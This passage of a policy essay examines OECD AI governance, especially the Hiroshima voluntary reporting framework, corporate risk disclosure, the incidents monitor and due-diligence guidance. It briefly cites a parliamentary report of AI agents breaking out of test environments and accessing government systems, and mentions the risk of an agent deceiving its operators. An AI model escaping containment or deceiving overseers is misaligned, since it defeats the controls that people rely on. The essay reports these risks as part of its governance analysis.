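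It can't show that the Principles caused a policy either. It covers only OECD members, all of which have adhered, so it has no non-Adherents to compare them with. A country with strong universities would probably do well on research whether or not it had adhered. Better evidence would come from comparing similar countries before and after one of them adhered, or from drafts showing that officials changed a law because of the Principles. Something close to the second kind of evidence exists for the EU's definition.

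### The OECD beside the UN, the G7 and the G20

The OECD has tried to answer the complaint about its membership through the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). In July 2024, GPAI and the OECD combined their AI work under the GPAI name, with support from the OECD Secretariat. OECD members and other GPAI members, such as India and Senegal, take part on an equal footing. GPAI had 46 members by February 2026. They decide on its work together, but only the OECD Council, where India has no vote, can amend the Recommendation.

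The United Nations has a much stronger claim to represent the world than the OECD. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every UN member, including poorer countries outside the OECD. But the panel does not prescribe policies and the Dialogue cannot impose rules, so the UN's approach, like the OECD's, lacks the penalties that some critics want.

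The OECD's advantages are a smaller group of governments, a large staff and years of data. It also works for the G7 and the G20, which can spread OECD wording quickly. But a different country chairs each group every year, and the new chair may have little interest in AI standards.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration named the OECD, the UN, the G7 and the G20 among the bodies that had proposed AI governance frameworks, and complained that too many such efforts promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct. It did support co-operation among like-minded countries, which is much of what the OECD does. Non-binding standards may be the most that Washington will accept, which is a practical argument for Cormann's approach. But the United States could also block a stricter Recommendation, which limits what he can achieve.

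Cormann set out his plans in *The Secretary-General's Strategic Orientations for 2027–30* (May 2026). He wants the OECD to remain a global reference point on AI and to promote interoperability, building on the existing Recommendation and on GPAI. He would encourage Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa to take part in OECD bodies and adhere to its standards. He also wants the OECD to contribute analysis to the UN and to use its own standards as a bridge between richer and poorer economies.

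He calls consensus one of the OECD's most valuable assets, and proposes to judge the organisation's success in 2030 by the quality of the policies that members agree on and adopt, and by improvements in people's lives. It would be harder to show that the AI Principles have improved people's lives, because the Index doesn't provide evidence about their effects.

The orientations are Cormann's and don't commit the members. At their meeting on 3 and 4 June 2026, ministers merely "noted" them, according to the OECD (2026). They also noted new guidance for companies on responsible AI and a trial version of a policy toolkit for governments. The meeting ended without an agreed ministerial statement, and Finland, which chaired it, issued its own.

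Even so, the Council welcomed a new Recommendation on quantum technologies at the same meeting. Members can apparently still agree on a non-binding standard for a new technology when they can't agree on a broader political text. Revising the AI Recommendation to include firmer duties would be harder, because each member would have to accept limits it can avoid under the current wording.

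## Whether voluntary reporting shows how AI risks are managed

Governments that adhere to the OECD AI Principles need to know how companies manage AI's risks, and the OECD finds out mostly by asking the companies. Its main tool is the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire that organisations answer voluntarily and publicly. The OECD also counts news reports of AI incidents and advises companies on how to look for possible harm.

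### From the G7's code to a questionnaire

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, when chatbots were spreading quickly. That September the OECD published a report for it, *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which drew on a survey of the G7 governments. They counted higher productivity among the technology's main benefits, and disinformation, copyright infringement and threats to privacy among its main risks. Later that year the G7 adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It asks them to take 11 actions:

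1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life.
2. Deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Publish each system's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses.
4. Share information and report incidents.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for managing AI risks.
6. Invest in security, including against insiders.
7. Help users recognise AI-generated content, where feasible.
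8. Prioritise research on safety and on risks to society.
9. Prioritise AI that helps with major problems such as climate change and disease.
10. Support international technical standards.
11. Control the quality of data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The G7 had no way to tell whether anyone was following the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) code of conduct. In March 2024 it committed to developing one with the OECD's help, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), a review by Bogen, Kerry and other researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) reports that twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft of the framework between 9 July and 6 September 2024. The OECD launched the finished version on 7 February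 2025.

### Who reports and who checks

An organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI can report if it is based in an OECD country, a GPAI country or an Adherent. China appears to fall into none of these groups, so developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek can't take part. Bogen and colleagues also counted 13 countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments support the Hiroshima process but whose companies are not eligible.

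The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions in seven sections. Topics included how an organisation classifies risks, how it tests a system before moving beyond development, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Most questions were open, with no set answer length. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimated that the whole questionnaire would take three to four hours, which is realistic for a large developer only if it draws on documents it already has.

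Organisations confirm that their answers are accurate, and the OECD publishes them in full. It "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them first. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the Secretariat checks that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but not whether the answers are true. It may remove an organisation from its public list if the organisation's conduct contradicts its report, but it does not carry out inspections, so it would have to learn this from someone else, such as a journalist or a whistleblower.

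### The case for voluntary reporting

When the framework launched, Cormann said it would let companies "share their practices and demonstrate their focus on safety, accountability, and transparency" (OECD). He expected comparable reports to build the trust in AI that he considers necessary for its wide adoption. His statement did not mention checking the companies' answers.

Companies mostly want to avoid answering similar questions in a different form for every government. Amanda Craig of Microsoft said the framework could streamline reporting and help align expectations (OECD, 2025). In *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, on the OECD's AI website, Paula Goldman of Salesforce, a business software company, argues that countries' differing definitions of risk and transparency are a major obstacle to responsible adoption. Business at OECD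 also welcomed a common format in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025), while stressing that reporting was voluntary.

The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, by Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, describes a comparison by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, between the current questionnaire and the EU's AI rules. In that comparison, 80% of the questions touch on matters the EU rules cover, and 58% of those, or about 46% of all the questions, align strongly or partially with the rules. A company that complies with EU law could therefore save some work by reusing a good deal of its evidence, but a Hiroshima report doesn't show that the company complies.

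According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, several participants also said that the exercise had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. These are good reasons for a company to fill in the questionnaire, but it can get these benefits even if its published answers tell outsiders very little.

### The first round

Totals for the first round differ because reports kept arriving. The OECD's list shows 19 reports by the end of April 2025, and *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, gives the same number. TELUS Digital, a technology services company, filed the twentieth in May, and the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed those 20 in September. Amazon, Hitachi and three others filed between October and December, bringing the total to 25. These last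 five came too late for the September analysis, although the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page describes it as covering all 25.

All 13 companies that pledged at the launch to report did so, although Amazon was six months late. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, all important developers, did not report in the first round, but a South Korean preparatory school and some very small consultancies did.

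The OECD found that organisations were using several layers of protection, such as filtering training data, testing systems in secure settings and releasing them gradually. Many had people deliberately attack their systems to find weaknesses, which is known as red teaming. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards when a model reaches them. Larger technology companies tended to have more advanced methods for assessing risks to society as a whole. Few organisations beyond the larger firms used watermarks or similar marks to identify AI-generated content.

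The OECD also acknowledged that the reports were sometimes hard to compare. Bogen and colleagues, who read 24 of them, explain why. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on a model. Many questions asked whether an organisation did something, but not exactly what it did. Most organisations didn't clearly separate measures they had in place from those they were planning, and they rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether the measures worked.

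Bogen and colleagues still consider the framework valuable. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all filed reports and donate to Brookings, and one of the review's contributors has since joined Amazon's cloud business. These ties are a reason for some caution about the review's praise, but less about its criticisms, which are unwelcome to those companies.

The OECD says participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports because it might penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. The concern is reasonable, because if one developer admits that its tests miss certain dangers and another claims to have no such problem, a ranking based on the reports alone could favour the second, even if its tests are worse. This problem arises largely because nobody checks the answers. An independent auditor could test both claims and give the first developer credit for its honesty.

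### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised framework on 28 May 2026. Cormann's deputy, Yasushi Masaki, said it would particularly help small and medium-sized firms (OECD). The new version combines tick-boxes with written answers, and marks which questions suit model developers, companies that build applications, and companies that put AI systems to use. It also has questions on AI agents, including whether a company can interrupt them and whether it logs their actions.

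More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version (OECD, 2026), and the OECD asked for reports by 1 September. It published 31 reports on 2 October and four more in November, according to its list. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported again, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, reported for the first time. Reports from France, which held the G7 presidency, rose from none to ten. But fewer than half of the organisations that pledged had filed by the end of November. Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral AI were among those that had not.

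The OECD has since invited reports until 15 January 2027 for its next full analysis (OECD's *Inside AI risk management*). Its staff have published some early results in their own names. In the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi report that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of the 26 described specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described looking beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems that an agent can reach. Much of the danger comes from that access, so an agent that can only draft an email is less risky than the same agent with access to a company's bank account.

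These figures are more comparable than anything from the first round, but they count what organisations say they do. For example, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* lets a company tick boxes to show that it tests AI in isolated environments and restricts the system's internet access, but readers can't tell from a tick whether the isolation works. Isolation sometimes fails. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, cites AI agents that had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems, and lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in regulation.

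### What companies leave out

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT's FutureTech research group, suggests that companies often omit the most serious AI risks when they choose which ones to discuss. The study covered the world's 100 largest companies by market value and another 100 picked at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The researchers collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company. They used a language model to find acknowledgements of 24 AI risks, and people checked its classifications. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it didn't describe a response.

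Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk at all. Saeri and colleagues estimate that the share among the largest 1,000 is 62%, plus or minus eight percentage points. Companies mentioned discrimination more often than any other risk. None of the top 100 acknowledged that AI might concentrate power, or that competition might lead developers to neglect safety, although AI experts had judged both to be among the most severe risks. Of the 13 general-purpose AI developers in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system acts against people's goals or values.

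The study measures what companies disclose, and a company may manage a risk well without mentioning it. The sample also excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no publicly traded shares when Saeri and colleagues chose it. Most of the 200 companies have never filed a Hiroshima report, so the results do not directly test the framework. They are better evidence of what happens when nobody gives companies a standard list of risks to address.

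Saeri and colleagues believe the Hiroshima framework shares this weakness, calling it "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". They add that version 2.0 has no questions about which risks a company faces or which measures address them, so a company could describe its procedures at length without naming any risks.

The OECD's new questionnaire mostly does not ask companies to connect their measures to particular kinds of risk. It does so for privacy, copyright and cybersecurity, but not for misalignment. The closest other question asks how a company decides that a severe risk is unreasonable. It invites but does not require examples of situations in which the company's systems could pose an intolerable risk. A useful version 3.0 could list the main risks and ask, for each, whether it applies, what the company does about it and what evidence shows that this works.

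### Whether AI reporting will follow climate reporting

Defenders of voluntary reporting can point to climate reporting. Companies first reported their emissions in inconsistent ways. In 2017 an international task force recommended a common format, which regulators later built into mandatory standards. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that after the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European competitors. On this view, even if the Hiroshima framework is weak now, it may give governments tested questions that they can later make compulsory.

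The parallel with emissions reporting holds for the format. Companies and officials learn which questions produce useful answers, and the changes between the two versions show that the OECD is learning too. The parallel is weaker for measurement, because an auditor can check tonnes of carbon dioxide against fuel bills, but there is no common unit for the risk that an AI agent will deceive its operators. The 8% cut also followed a legal requirement, so it is evidence for mandatory rather than voluntary disclosure.

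Some reporting on AI risks is already compulsory. The EU requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office, and California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance elsewhere. The Hiroshima framework may help make such laws compatible, but it would show more about how companies manage risk if governments made some answers compulsory and paid for people to check them.

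### Counting incidents

The OECD also has a source that doesn't depend on what companies say about themselves. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, launched in 2023, uses software to find incidents and hazards in news from around the world. The software groups articles about the same event, so that each event should count only once, and sorts events by features such as the kind of harm and the industry.

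According to figures Cormann has cited, reports of AI incidents and hazards rose from 92 a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025, an increase of roughly 250%. Some or all of that increase could reflect more reporting rather than more harm. If 1,000 harmful events happened every month in both years, and journalists reported 9.2% of them in 2022 and 32.4% in 2025, the count would rise by the same amount. Journalists did become far more interested in AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

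More people were also using AI, so the number of incidents could rise even if each use became safer. The total includes hazards, which have not yet caused harm, and counts a chatbot's embarrassing mistake the same as a death. It also misses harms that never reach the news, such as when a biased hiring tool rejects applicants who don't know a machine made the decision. Actual harm could therefore have grown more or less than the count.

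Better data would require consistent reports from the people who know what happened. In February 2025, two months after Cormann called in Belgrade for a common format, the OECD published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, though work on it had begun before his speech. The framework has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses it. The criteria cover what happened and when, who suffered harm and how badly, and details of the AI system, such as its task and the data it used. With these details, an investigator could notice, for example, that the same model had failed in a hospital in Canada and a clinic in Japan.

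However, the format doesn't oblige anyone to report. Where the law requires reports, the information may remain confidential. Saeri and colleagues note that California's incident reports are not public. Confidentiality may encourage candour, but the OECD's monitor can't count incidents that only a regulator knows about. To tell whether AI is becoming safer, governments would also need to know how much people use it, just as air safety officials compare crashes with the number of flights.

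### Due diligence and complaints

In 2026 the OECD also published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Due diligence here means that a business looks for harm it might cause or contribute to, and acts on what it finds. The approach builds on *Advancing Accountability in AI*, a 2023 OECD report that combined the AI Principles with existing risk-management methods. It set out four steps: define the system and its context, assess the risks, treat them, and govern the process through monitoring, documentation and consultation.

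A retailer buying software to rank job applicants could ask the supplier how it performs for different groups, check whether it rejects older applicants more often, change or stop using it if so, and offer a fresh review to people it had wrongly turned down. Under this method, the company starts with a possible harm and then chooses a measure, which would produce the link between risks and measures that Saeri and colleagues found missing from most public reports. Version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire lists the guidance among the standards a company can say it uses, but that answer is no more verified than the others.

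The guidance isn't law, but companies may still find it useful for meeting legal duties. *New Issue Brief Breaks Down OECD’s Guidelines*, from the American sustainability consultancy G&Institute, announces a comparison between the guidance and existing AI legislation. The guidance also has some support from an older OECD instrument, the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which set out how governments expect companies to behave at home and abroad. Companies follow the Guidelines voluntarily, but the roughly 50 governments that have signed up to them must each maintain a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and handles complaints.

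A trade union could complain to one of these offices that a multinational's scheduling software was harming workers and that the company had never looked into it. The office would decide whether the complaint deserved further attention, offer mediation, and publish a statement at the end. The union could cite the new guidance to show what a careful company would have done. It could also cite the company's Hiroshima report if that report described checks the company never made.

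A National Contact Point can't fine the company, order it to switch off the software or force it to hand over test results, and the company can refuse mediation. Some countries' offices state whether a company followed the Guidelines, while others only describe the process and make recommendations. A bad finding can still embarrass a company, worry its investors and, in a few countries, lead to the loss of government help with exports. The guidance therefore has a little force against a multinational that cares about its reputation, but it gives much less protection against a dangerous model, because a complaint usually comes after the harm and can take a year or more to resolve.
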